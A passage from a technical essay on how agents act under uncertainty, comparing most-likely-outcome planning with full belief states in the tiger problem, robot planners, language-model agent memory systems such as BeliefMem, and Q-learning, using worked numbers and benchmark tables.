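| Mode-only | 19.16 | 20.14 | 23.83 | 1 |
| Up to one surprise | 16.42 | 15.51 | 20.69 | 26 to 136 |
| Up to three surprises | 16.10 | 15.03 | 20.15 | 3,640 to 8,093 |
| All probabilities | 16.03 | 14.96 | 20.00 | 6,813 to 8,244 |

Mode-only planning takes between 19% and 35% more moves than the best possible plan, even though the agent can always recover from a surprise here. Preparing for one surprise removes more than 80% of those extra moves in each case and takes less than 2% of the time that full planning does. Preparing for three removes nearly all of them but saves little time, and for the third finish line it takes longer than using the full model.

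Pineda and Zilberstein also set a fixed limit on how long the planners could compute before each move. With 0.2 seconds or less, planners that allowed for one surprise did best. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per move to do about as well. As in Russell and Subramanian's deadline example, the best program depends on the time available.

An agent that can store only one outcome per action may do better to store one that isn't the most likely. Pineda and Zilberstein show this with a harder set of tire problems, in which roads form a triangle and only some stops have spares. They tested two planners that each stored one outcome per action. The first assumed no flats, which they describe as the more likely outcome, and reached the goal in 30, 10 and 4 of 50 trials on the three smallest problems and never on the other seven. The second assumed a flat on every drive and succeeded in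 all 50 trials on nine of the ten problems, and in 28 on the largest, where it ran out of time.

Always assuming the worst would do poorly on the racetrack, so it is not a general solution. Pineda and Zilberstein found no simple rule for picking the outcome, so they had a program try every possible choice on a small problem, simulate the results, and keep the best choice for larger problems. For the travel domain, it chose the improbable successes. For the exploding blocks, it chose a mixture in which a block explodes when the robot puts it on the table (an outcome with probability 0.4) but does not explode when the robot puts it on another block (probability 0.9). This pushes the planner toward the less risky places to put a block. The finished planner need not contain any probabilities, although the simulations used to choose its outcomes did.

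On the exploding blocks, even planning for a well-chosen outcome wasn't enough. With k = 0 the planner succeeded at all on only three of ten problems. With k = 3 it reached the goal in 252 of 500 trials, compared with 200 for the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan and 187 for both mode-only FF-Replan and RFF.

### Determinization in 2025 and 2026

Robot researchers still use FF-Replan when computing power is limited. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) uses it for that reason in a mobile robot that must put an umbrella in a bag without knowing where either is. The robot plans as if each object were in its most likely place. If the umbrella isn't there, the robot assumes the next most likely place and plans again. It can do this only because it stored the full ranking of places rather than just the most likely one.

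This method can make a robot travel much farther than necessary. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on a kitchen table along the way. FF-Replan generally goes to the desk first and comes back if the cup isn't there. Suppose the desk is 10 meters away, the table is halfway, and the cup is on the desk with probability 0.6 and on the table with probability 0.4. Going straight to the desk takes an average of 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 12 meters. Checking the table first reduces this to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 meters. *POrTAL*'s own planner still determinizes the problem and calls a classical planner, but it combines the plans into a tree that covers several possibilities.

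*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses the all-outcomes method for the narrower job of finding landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must satisfy at some point. Ignoring probabilities does no harm here, because any course of events that reaches the goal in the real problem is also a plan in the all-outcomes version. Any condition that all those plans share is therefore necessary whichever outcomes occur. The planner can then aim for the landmarks while using the real probabilities to choose its actions.

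FF-Replan also depends on noticing when something has gone wrong. This was easy in the competitions because the server reported the exact state after every action. The robots in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) rely on vision-language models, AI systems that interpret camera images, whose output can change drastically from one image to the next. A robot that replanned whenever an observation differed from its expectations might never stop replanning. The paper's system therefore keeps a belief state and replans when the plan becomes too improbable, when the next action looks unsafe, or when the plan runs out before reaching the goal. A robot that stored only its best guess could not make the first of these checks.

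## The tiger problem: acting when the state is hidden

Unlike FF-Replan in the competitions, many agents cannot see the exact state and have to infer it from clues. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard example. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors, with equal probability, and a reward of 10 is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side 15% of the time.

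Suppose the agent is about to open a door that is safe with probability b. Then

EU(open) = 10 × b − 100 × (1 − b) = 110b − 100.

With no information, b is 0.5 and opening a door is worth −45. After one growl, the door on the other side is safe with probability 0.85, but opening it is still worth −6.5. If a second growl comes from the same side as the first, the probability rises to

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97

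and opening the door is worth about +6.7.

A mode-only agent records "tiger on the left" after one growl from the left, and its record is the same after two. It should listen again after one growl but open the right-hand door after two, so the proof from the roof example applies. (A language-model agent that writes only "tiger on the left" in its notes has the same problem.)

### How long to listen

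A growl from the left and a growl from the right cancel out and return the agent to 50%. Its belief therefore depends only on the lead, which is the number of growls on one side minus the number on the other. The table shows the agent's average result if it listens until it reaches a chosen lead and then opens the door on the side with fewer growls.

| Lead before opening | Chance of the safe door | Listens per round | Total per round | Total per action |
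|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | **1.08** |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | **5.2** | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.63 |

For a single round with no hurry, a lead of three is best. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues, so extra listening delays the next reward. Later rewards also count for less, so the best policy is to wait for a lead of only two. Lowering listening accuracy from 85% to 65% raised the required lead to five.

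The best action also depends on how many actions are left. On its last action, the agent should open a door only if b is above 0.9, because the alternative is to listen for a reward of −1. With two actions left, it should listen however confident it is. If it opens a door now, the tiger moves, and the agent will know too little on its last turn to do anything but listen. It listens once either way, but if it listens first, it learns something before it opens the door.

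### Updating a belief state

In the tiger problem, the belief state comes down to a single number, since the probabilities of the two positions add up to one. In general, it gives a probability b(s) for every state s. After taking action a and observing o, the agent works out its new belief state b′ as follows:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over all the old states gives the probability of having arrived in s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. The agent multiplies this by the probability of making that observation in s′, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new probabilities add up to one. A Markov decision process with a hidden state and observations of this kind is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

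Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with a goal in square 3. The agent recognizes the goal when it gets there, but the other squares look alike. Each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, then moves east twice without seeing the goal.

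| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0.736 |

After the first move, squares 2 and 4 are tied. Suppose a mode-only agent settles on square 2 and treats that as certain. When it moves east again and doesn't see the goal, it can only conclude that the move went the wrong way and that it is in square 1. The actual probability of that is 0.1. Because the agent ruled out square 4 after the first observation, it will now keep heading east, although the goal is probably one step to the west.

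### Why the agent can forget what it heard

Simeone's proof that the belief state is all an agent needs for a single decision takes only a few lines. Let a(o) be the action the agent takes after observing o. Its average utility is

Σ P(o) × [ Σ P(s | o) × U(s, a(o)) ]

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner sum over states. What the agent does after one observation has no effect on the terms for the others, so it can maximize each bracket separately. Inside the bracket, the observation affects the choice only through P(s | o), which is the belief state. If two observations lead to the same belief state, the same action is best after both, and the agent gains nothing by remembering which one it made.

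The same is true of a series of decisions. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the agent has the correct belief state, its past actions and observations add no information about the current state. An agent that has heard left, right, left and left can act exactly like one that has heard left twice.

The belief state is sufficient, but an agent built for one fixed problem may need less. In the tiger problem, it can just track how many more growls it has heard from one side than the other. Kaelbling and colleagues converted their solution into a small diagram that specifies what to do after each growl, so the agent doesn't need to store probabilities. They still needed the probabilities to produce the diagram, and a change in the payoffs or in how accurately the agent hears could require a new one.

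These results also assume that the agent's model is right. Suppose the agent believes its hearing is 85% accurate, when the true figure is 65%. It opens a door at a lead of two, with 97% confidence, but the door is safe only 78% of the time and opening it is worth −14.7 on average. Simeone considers an agent that has to rely on someone else's predictions. The agent does best to take them at face value if they are calibrated, which means that events given a probability of 97% happen 97% of the time. Calibrated predictions may still be useless. A forecaster who ignores every growl and always gives each door 50% is perfectly calibrated, but an agent relying on this forecaster would never find out which door to open.

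### Working from a set of states

The risk-averse agent from the roof example, which wants the best utility it can guarantee with a probability of 95%, can choose its action using only a set of states. After one growl, any set with a probability of at least 95% has to include both positions of the tiger. The worst case for opening either door is then −100, so the agent listens again. After two growls from the same side, one position has a probability of 97%, so the set needs only that position. The agent opens the other door, where it expects to get 10. For a 99% guarantee, it would need to hear three more growls from one side than from the other.

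Simeone proves that this works by considering any one action. Let v be the highest utility that the action reaches or exceeds with at least 95% probability. The states where it does so have a total probability of at least 95%, so they form an allowed set whose worst case is at least v. No allowed set has a worst case above v, because the action would then reach that higher utility with at least 95% probability, contradicting the definition of v. The best worst case over the allowed sets is therefore exactly v. This holds for every action, so an agent that picks the set and action with the best worst case also gets the best 95% guarantee.

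Designers can sometimes build such sets without knowing the probabilities. A method called conformal prediction uses past examples to build sets that contain the true state at least 95% of the time, averaged over observations. This guarantee is weaker because the sets might contain the true state 99% of the time after clear observations and only 80% of the time after confusing ones.

### What listening is worth

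Listening doesn't move the tiger. It helps only because the agent may choose differently afterwards. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation, minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

VOI = Σ P(o) × max EU(a | o) − max EU(a)

Each "max" stands for the best available action. This value is never negative for an agent that updates correctly, since the agent can ignore what it learns, but it may still be smaller than what the agent gives up to observe.

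Suppose the agent can also walk away from the doors, for a utility of 0. It should walk away if it has to decide with no information or after only one growl, since opening a door after one growl has an expected utility of −6.5. One growl alone therefore adds no value. But two growls agree 74.5% of the time, and the agent can then open a door for an expected 6.7. Two growls together therefore add 0.745 × 6.7 = 5.0, while listening for them lowers utility by only 2. The agent has to plan at least two growls ahead, because if it considers only whether the next growl alone justifies listening, it will never start, even if its belief state is perfect.

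Planning ahead doesn't help an agent that treats its guess as certain. If it gives one state a probability of 1, every other state has a probability of 0, and these zeros stay at 0 because the update only multiplies them. The agent therefore expects to have the same belief whatever it hears. Both terms in the formula equal the utility of the best action in that state, so the value of information is 0. If the agent is certain that the tiger is on the left, it expects 10 for opening the right-hand door now and 9 for listening first, so it opens the door.

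In Kaelbling and colleagues' model, every action can both change the world and bring information. A robot that drives into a wall, for example, learns that it was in a dead end. An agent that plans over belief states takes both effects into account, so it doesn't need a separate motive for gathering information.

### Two shortcuts

Planning over belief states takes a lot of computation, so many robots keep a full belief state but plan as if they could see the actual state. The designer first solves the easier problem in which the state is visible. This gives, for each state s and action a, the expected utility Q(s, a) of doing a in s and acting as well as possible from then on.

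The most-likely-state rule picks the action that is best in the most probable state. Dervish, a Stanford robot, used this rule to win the office delivery event at a national robot competition in 1994, where it was the only robot to complete the final trial. In one building, its sensors missed 40% of closed doors and reported a closed door at 30% of plain stretches of wall. Dervish kept a list of the places it might be, with a weight for each, and planned a route from the most likely one. It updated the weights as it drove, and replanned if the most likely place was no longer on its route.

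Dervish was often wrong about its position by a door or two, but this rarely mattered, because it was nearly always right about which hallway it was in, and the best action anywhere in that hallway was to keep driving. It also recovered from mistakes. The correct place stayed on its list of possible places and rose to the top after one or more good readings, whereas a robot that kept only the most likely place would have deleted it.

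With four actions and 15 possible sensor readings, a ten-step plan that allowed for every reading would have meant searching about 6 × 10^17 states, compared with about a million for Dervish's method. But Dervish's designers warned that the method could be deadly in a building with staircases, where the robot might do something irreversible before it discovered its mistake. They also added a detour that the most-likely-state rule would never have produced. When the robot thought it had reached the goal but the second most likely place was also quite likely, it drove to the end of the hallway to find out where it was, then came back.

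Finding the optimal policy is generally intractable, so *Acting Uncertainty* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien, 1996) compared various shortcuts in simulation and on a robot. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces* (Brooks, 2007) later found that, on a real robot, planning with the whole probability distribution was significantly more robust than planning with only the most likely states and outcomes.

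The other shortcut, QMDP, comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It uses the whole belief state to choose an action, picking the one with the highest value of

Σ b(s) × Q(s, a).

In the repeated tiger game, the most-likely-state rule never listens, because listening is not the best action in either state. It opens a door at random and loses 45 per round on average. QMDP values later turns as if the agent could see the tiger and collect 10 on each, whatever it does now. The actions therefore differ only in their immediate payoffs, which are 110b − 100 for opening a door and −1 for listening. QMDP listens until b is above 0.9, which takes a lead of two, so it follows the best policy.

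QMDP listens in the tiger game without placing any value on what it hears. Spaan (2012) explains in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that QMDP assumes all uncertainty about the state will disappear after one action, so it has no reason to accept a penalty in exchange for information. It listens only because listening carries the smallest penalty of any way to avoid opening a door. Suppose the agent can also wait, which carries a penalty of 0.5 and produces no growl. QMDP chooses this over listening. Waiting gives it no information, so it faces the same choice on the next turn and waits forever.

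QMDP can work well when the agent gains information while doing something else, as a robot does when it passes doors on its way down a hallway. Spaan notes that QMDP fails on problems that require the agent to gather information repeatedly.

Some robot planners use a single number to measure how uncertain the robot is about its position, and choose routes that keep this number low. Spaan warns that such methods are likely to fail when the belief state has several separate peaks. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of a building, on either the fourth or the seventh floor. Averaging those positions would put it between the fifth and sixth floors.

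### The cost of exact beliefs

To update its belief state, an agent may have to consider every pair of old and new states. With 1,000 states, that is up to a million multiplications after each observation.

Planning is harder still. A complete plan for the tiger problem specifies what to do after every possible series of growls. There are 3 such plans for one action, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of them are never the best choice, and with two actions left the agent needs only five of the 27. Kaelbling and colleagues wrote an algorithm that avoids listing all the useless plans, but even this became impractical at around 15 states and 15 observations. Later programs handle much larger problems by planning only for a sample of the belief states that the agent might reach. Others use rough estimates to find the most promising action, then work out exactly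 how the belief state would change for that action alone.

*Control when confidence is costly* (Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) studies an agent that chooses how precise its beliefs should be. The agent tries to stay close to a target, like a hummingbird feeding at a flower, while random disturbances push it away and its senses give noisy readings. Its belief about its position is a bell curve. Even in problems this simple, the number of operations needed to update the belief grows with the cube of the number of quantities tracked, so tracking twice as many takes about eight times as many operations. The agent's penalty grows with its distance from the target, the effort of moving, and the precision of its beliefs, measured in bits of information.

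If precision carries no penalty, the agent should update its beliefs exactly. If the penalty is high, the agent can do better overall with a vaguer belief. It uses fewer bits by updating with deliberately inaccurate assumptions about how the world behaves, and makes up for the resulting errors with stronger movements. In Olivos Castillo and colleagues' words, it "moves more to think less". Exact updating remains the best strategy in volatile worlds.

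The agent doesn't work out this compromise itself. Olivos Castillo and colleagues found the best strategies by numerical optimization, using the true behavior of the world. An agent that had to find its own strategy would need computation for that too, and would first have to learn how the world behaves.

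## Language-model agents that store one conclusion in memory

A language-model agent is a text-generating model that can call tools, read the results and choose what to do next. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents keep notes in an external memory and look up the relevant ones later. These notes usually state a conclusion, such as "the user prefers trains", and leave out how sure the agent was and what else might be true.

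*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an online service, API X, and has several calls time out. The agent notes "API X failed". In later sessions it reads the note and avoids the service, so it never finds out whether the service is working again. The paper calls this a self-reinforcing error.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the fault was temporary, each call subtracts 1 point, and a successful call adds 10. Trying again then gains an average of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 points. An agent that treats the note as certain calculates 0 × 10 − 1 = −1 and doesn't try.

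That calculation covers a single call. If the agent will need the service ten times, it also learns from one retry whether the other nine calls are worth making. Let p be the probability that the fault has gone, and suppose the agent gives up after one more failure. Retrying is worth 90p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 1.1%. An agent certain about the fault puts no value on this information, just as an agent certain about where the tiger is sees no point in listening.

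The problem is worse for pessimistic notes. If the agent wrongly notes that API X works, it will call the service, see it fail and correct the note. If it wrongly notes that the service should be avoided, it won't make the call that would show the mistake. Overwriting the note when new evidence does arrive only partly solves this, because "API X is operational" is just as categorical, and the agent will reverse it at the next timeout.

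The simplest fix may be to give the note an expiry date. An agent that deletes the note after a week loses 1 per week if the fault is permanent, but if the fault was temporary, it finds out within a week. The agent doesn't need probabilities for this, although whoever sets the date has to judge how long faults tend to last.

### What the agent loses with its counts

Suppose one tool has worked in 6 of 10 calls and another in 600 of 1,000. An agent that stores only "usually works" or "60%" for each can't tell the two records apart. If the next five calls to each tool fail, the first tool's record falls to 6 of 15, or 40%, and the agent should drop the label "usually works". The second tool's record falls only to 600 of 1,005, or 59.7%, so the agent should keep the label for that tool. An agent without the counts has to treat both tools the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

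The usual way to keep this information is a Beta distribution, which describes an agent's uncertainty about a success rate. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the distribution after s successes and f failures has parameters α = s + 1 and β = f + 1, a mean of α / (α + β), and a variance of

αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)].

*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that keeps such a distribution for each procedure it has learned. For the two tools above, the means are 0.58 and 0.60, but the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.015.

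An agent can get much the same benefit by storing a confidence C together with a weight W for the evidence behind it. *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) does this for a user's feelings about things. When new evidence P arrives with strength S, the program updates both numbers:

C_new = (C × W + P × S) / (W + S)

W_new = W + S

Five contrary observations (P = 0, S = 1 each) lower the confidence from C = 0.6 to 0.4 if W was 10, but only to 0.597 if W was 1,000. The agent has to store one extra number, W, with each note.

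Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, point out that a plain success rate also misleads an agent choosing between memories. Advice that worked the one time the agent tried it scores 100%, ahead of advice that worked 97 times out of 100. Ranking them by the means of the corresponding Beta distributions, 0.67 and 0.96, puts the well-tested advice first.

### How BeliefMem works

Liao and colleagues' own system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions about each attribute of the world, such as the status of API X. It works like this:

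1. A language model reads each new observation, extracts the conclusions it supports, and gives each one a score for how strong the support is.
2. A new conclusion enters the memory with a score between 0.7 and 0.9.
3. If the conclusion is already there, its score goes up.
4. If the observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25. The program keeps the previous score as history.
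5. When the agent needs an attribute, it sees up to four candidates with their scores.

Step 3 uses a rule called noisy-OR. If the old score is p and the new evidence has strength Δ, the new score is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. With p and Δ both at 0.7, the score rises to 0.91, then to 0.973 after another observation of the same strength, and then reaches the maximum. The rule treats 1 − p as the chance that all the earlier evidence was misleading, and multiplies it by the chance that the new evidence is misleading too. This makes sense if the observations are independent. Ten timeouts in the same minute probably have one cause, but noisy-OR counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

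The scores of rival conclusions need not add up to one, and Liao and colleagues state that they are "not calibrated probabilities". BeliefMem's scores also don't preserve the number of observations behind each conclusion. A conclusion with four supporting observations and one with 400 can both have a score of 0.99, and a single contrary observation lowers both to 0.25. If each observation supports just one conclusion, the one supported by the latest observation always ranks first, because its rivals have all dropped to 0.25. A single observation can therefore replace the top conclusion as easily as if the agent had overwritten a note.

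Unlike a single note, a list of scored candidates keeps the losing one visible. Suppose the score for "temporary fault" has dropped to 0.25 after another timeout. An agent that reads this score as a probability values a retry at 0.25 × 10 − 1 = +1.5, so it tries again and may find that the fault was temporary after all. But 0.25 is a fixed setting and may be far from the real probability. If each call subtracted 3 instead of 1, a retry with a 40% chance of success would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 3 = +1, but an agent using the stored score would value it at 0.25 × 10 − 3 = −0.5.

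### What the benchmarks measured

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on two benchmarks. LoCoMo consists of questions about long conversations spread over up to 35 sessions, and its F1 score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. In ALFWorld, a text game, an agent does household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it somewhere, without knowing where the objects are. The table includes two cut-down versions of BeliefMem, one that hides the scores from the agent and one that keeps only the top conclusion for each attribute. The LoCoMo results are for the language model GPT-4o-mini.

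| Memory system | LoCoMo (F1) | ALFWorld (% of tasks completed) |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | **42.4** | **59.9** |
| BeliefMem, scores hidden | 28.5 | 51.8 |
| BeliefMem, top conclusion only | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| Mem0 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| A-MEM | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| MemoryBank | 6.7 | 38.0 |
| ReadAgent | 9.2 | 54.0 |
| No memory | not tested | 22.4 |

BeliefMem has the best average on both benchmarks, but its lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Mem0's developers reported 41.0 on LoCoMo, well above the 35.2 that Liao and colleagues got in their own run. BeliefMem's 59.9% on ALFWorld is the highest of six test results, each for a different memory size, and the lowest was 50.4%. The largest memory scored 58.7%, and two of the intermediate sizes scored about the same as ReadAgent. With 274 test tasks, each average has a standard error of about three percentage points from chance alone.

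The version with only the top conclusion loses 31 points on ALFWorld and 20 on LoCoMo, but these losses don't measure only what uncertainty is worth. Liao and colleagues also class Mem0 as a system that stores single conclusions, and it beats this version by 11 points on ALFWorld and 13 on LoCoMo. Storing single conclusions can't explain that gap, so some of the loss must come from removing parts of a system designed to work with them.

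Some of the deleted alternatives may also have been true. A person can have several hobbies, for example, so a memory that keeps only the most likely one loses facts as well as uncertainty. Hiding only the scores is a better test of their value, because the agent still sees every candidate. This lowers the result by 8 points on ALFWorld and 14 on LoCoMo, so on ALFWorld most of the benefit comes from having the candidates.

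Liao and colleagues also tested how well BeliefMem corrects mistakes. They took 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion ranked high and the right one ranked too low for the agent to retrieve. They then gave the memory ten updates, drawn at random from correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem moved the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stores single conclusions, after an average of 4.75 updates. But the agent with the note about API X stays wrong because it never collects new observations. In this test the experimenters supplied them, so the results don't show whether BeliefMem would lead an agent to collect them itself.

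### Other tests of the same idea

The closest independent test comes from Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, who built a different system, Nous. It stores a proper probability distribution for each attribute and updates it by Bayes' rule. Singh replaced this update with a rule that simply believes the latest statement, and asked both versions 385 LoCoMo questions. The F1 scores were 36.8 with the distribution and 36.3 without it. Singh's explanation is that people in these conversations seldom contradict themselves, so the newest statement is nearly always right. (LoCoMo is also an imperfect yardstick. An audit that Singh cites found errors in about 6.4% of its reference answers.)

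The update had another handicap, which was that Nous gave every statement the same reliability. Suppose someone says firmly that Ana lives in Boston, and two others then say they vaguely recall that she lives in Leeds. With equal reliabilities, Leeds wins by two to one. If the firm statement is 95% reliable and the vague ones are 60% reliable, the odds in favor of Boston are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 8.4 to 1,

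or about 89%. Singh had a language model estimate reliability from phrases like "I think" and "confirmed", then tested the system on invented scenarios with conflicting statements. Nous gave the current value correctly every time in the four realistic kinds of scenario. Believing the latest statement scored 67%, and a language model that read all the statements scored 90%. In a fifth kind, where the false statements were the confident ones, Nous scored zero. Singh had written the scenarios so that confidence usually went with truth, and how often it does so in real conversations is a separate question.

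Nous also has a gradual version of the expiry date. When an attribute gets no new evidence, its distribution drifts toward equal probabilities. If the agent is 98% sure that API X is down and the gap between 98% and 50% shrinks by a tenth each day, the probability that the service works rises from 2% to 11% in two days, which is enough to justify a call that costs 1 and pays 10 if the service works. The LoCoMo questions never triggered this feature, so Singh has no evidence on how well it works.

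*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) kept the stored facts the same and varied only what the agent could learn about unseen objects. One version told the agent that it hadn't yet seen an object, such as an egg, and the other listed the places where the object might be. The list consistently helped two smaller language models in ALFWorld and a game of science experiments. But Kumar and colleagues had hand-coded the game's placement rules into the list, so it gave the agent extra knowledge of the game as well as a record of its uncertainty.

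In a further test, some places were more likely than others, and agents had either a list with probabilities or a shuffled list without them. They eventually completed about as many tasks with either list, but did so sooner with the probabilities. With five possible places and the experiment's pattern of probabilities, searching from most to least likely takes an average of two searches, compared with three in random order.

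Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, already did well in these two games without the lists and gained little from them, but it gained substantially in a harder navigation game. An external record of uncertainty may therefore be unnecessary when the model can track the possibilities itself.

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) expresses certainty in words instead of numbers. One small language model writes a list of claims about the world, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown", and another uses the list to choose actions. When the researchers trained the system with only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", its average success rate in three text games fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with one pair of models and from 72.8% to 68.3% with another. This tests degrees of certainty more directly than BeliefMem's experiment does, because the rest of the design stayed the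 same.

The labels helped even though they were inaccurate as probabilities. The researchers converted them to numbers and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). It improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over a game, which is still worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would have scored. Part of the error may come from the conversion, which counted "unknown" as a probability of zero. The model that chooses actions was trained alongside the one that writes the labels, so it could learn what "probable" meant in practice.

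BEAM, a system built by Xu and colleagues, counters self-reinforcing error by choosing memories partly at random. It gives each memory a Beta distribution for how useful it will be on the current task, draws one value from each distribution, and uses the memories with the highest draws. With distributions based on the counts above, the advice that worked once would beat the advice that worked 97 times out of 100 in about 8% of draws. The agent therefore keeps testing memories it has little evidence about. On reasoning and coding problems, BEAM averaged 53.4% with one language model and 54.6% with another, compared with 48.7% and 49.4% for MemRL, which gives each memory a single value. But BEAM differs from MemRL in other ways too, including an extra step that combines the chosen memories into new advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distributions either.

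Storing single conclusions can also work well. PlugMem (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores plain statements without probabilities, and it beat both general-purpose and specialized memories on three benchmarks. It links each statement to the episodes it came from. Unlike an agent that stores only a label, an agent with such links could go back and recount the evidence, as long as it hasn't deleted the episodes. In *Beyond Heuristics*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that memory systems should estimate the long-term value of each deletion and how uncertain that estimate is, and avoid deleting when they are unsure. They haven't tested this framework.

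### One best theory or a weighted mixture

An agent with many theories about how the world works faces the same choice. It can predict with a mixture, which is the average of the theories' predictions weighted by each theory's current probability. Or it can use only the theory with the highest product of prior weight and fit to the data, which is often much easier to compute than the mixture.

*Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) compares the two methods by adding up their expected squared prediction errors over an unlimited series of observations. If the agent initially gave the true theory weight w, the total error is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture and 1/w + ln(1/w) for the selected theory.

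| Initial weight of the true theory | Bound for the mixture | Bound for one selected theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,007 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,014 |

The second bound is exponentially larger than the first. Poland and Hutter give an example in which the selected theory does this badly. In a version of their example about a tool, an agent has 1,000 theories with equal weights. Under one theory, the tool will always work. Under the others, it will break for good on day 1, day 2, and so on up to day 999. In fact, it always works.

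On the first morning, the mixture gives the tool a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking that day. That chance rises as the agent rules out theories, but the total error over all the days is only about 1.3. The selection method compares the best theory that predicts a break today with the best theory that predicts no break. Both theories fit the past perfectly and have the same weight, so the method puts the chance of a break at 50%. It does this 999 days in a row, and its total error is about 500.

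This version of the method picks a separate best theory for each possible next observation. The more common version picks one theory and uses only its prediction, and Poland and Hutter prove a bound for it that also grows in proportion to 1/w.

These bounds are upper limits on error, so they don't imply that selecting one theory usually leads to exponentially more errors. Both totals are finite, so both methods eventually predict well if the true theory is on the list. When the theories form a continuous range, such as every possible bias of a coin, the two methods often do about equally well. In a follow-up, *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, Poland and Hutter study which sets of theories allow this, since the larger bound can be accurate even for some sets of theories about coin tosses.

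The bound for the selected theory also assumes that the agent keeps the other theories and the past data, and selects again after every observation. An agent that stores only the selected theory has no such guarantee. If it deletes the true theory early on, it can't select that theory later, and its errors may never stop.

Neither bound covers an agent whose actions determine what it observes. In Poland and Hutter's setting, observations keep arriving whatever the agent predicts, but an agent that avoids API X learns nothing more about it. Even an agent with a full mixture will stop calling the API once the probability it assigns to the API working is too low to justify a retry. With ten calls ahead, that threshold is about 1.1%, so an agent that puts the probability at 1% will stay away even if the fault is gone.

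## Q-learning and MuZero: storing values instead of probabilities

Expected utility is a standard for choices, so an agent that always picks the best action meets it even if it stores no probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that habits and settled plans can produce good choices with little or no calculation.

This is a serious objection to the idea that bounded agents must represent uncertainty. But an agent that doesn't calculate still needs a method, other than luck, for arriving at the best action. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one such method.

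### Learning the value of a climb

A Q-learning agent stores one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates how much total reward the agent will get if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. After each action, the agent changes the number a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it is in now, and "max" picks the highest value it has stored for that situation. The number γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how far one experience moves the stored value. Both lie between 0 and 1.

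For the climber stranded on the roof, the episode ends after one choice, so the update rule simplifies to Q ← Q + α × (r − Q). The reward is 1 for a safe climb, 0 for a fall and 1 − c for calling, where c is 0.1. If all values start at 0 and α is 0.1, a safe climb raises the value of climbing to 0.1, a fall then lowers it to 0.09, and another safe climb raises it to 0.181. After many climbs it hovers around 0.6. If α is instead 1/n on the nth climb, the stored value is the exact average reward so far and settles at 0.6. The value of calling settles at 0.9, so the agent calls. On the easy roof, the agent climbs because the value of climbing ends up at 0.99.

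The agent chooses correctly on both roofs without storing a distribution. The proof against the mode-only agent doesn't apply, because the two roofs now have different records. It will never apply as long as the utilities stay the same and the stored values are accurate, because two situations with the same expected utility for every action also have the same best action.

Storing an average utility also works where storing an average outcome failed. The boiler's owner could not tell from a mean repair time of four hours whether to go ahead. With a stored average utility of 0.7 for the repair and 0.8 for the fallback, the owner would choose the fallback.

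The drawback is that the agent needs around 100 climbs, about 40 of them fatal, to learn the value of the dangerous climb to within about 0.1. So it has to learn in a simulator or from records of other people's climbs.

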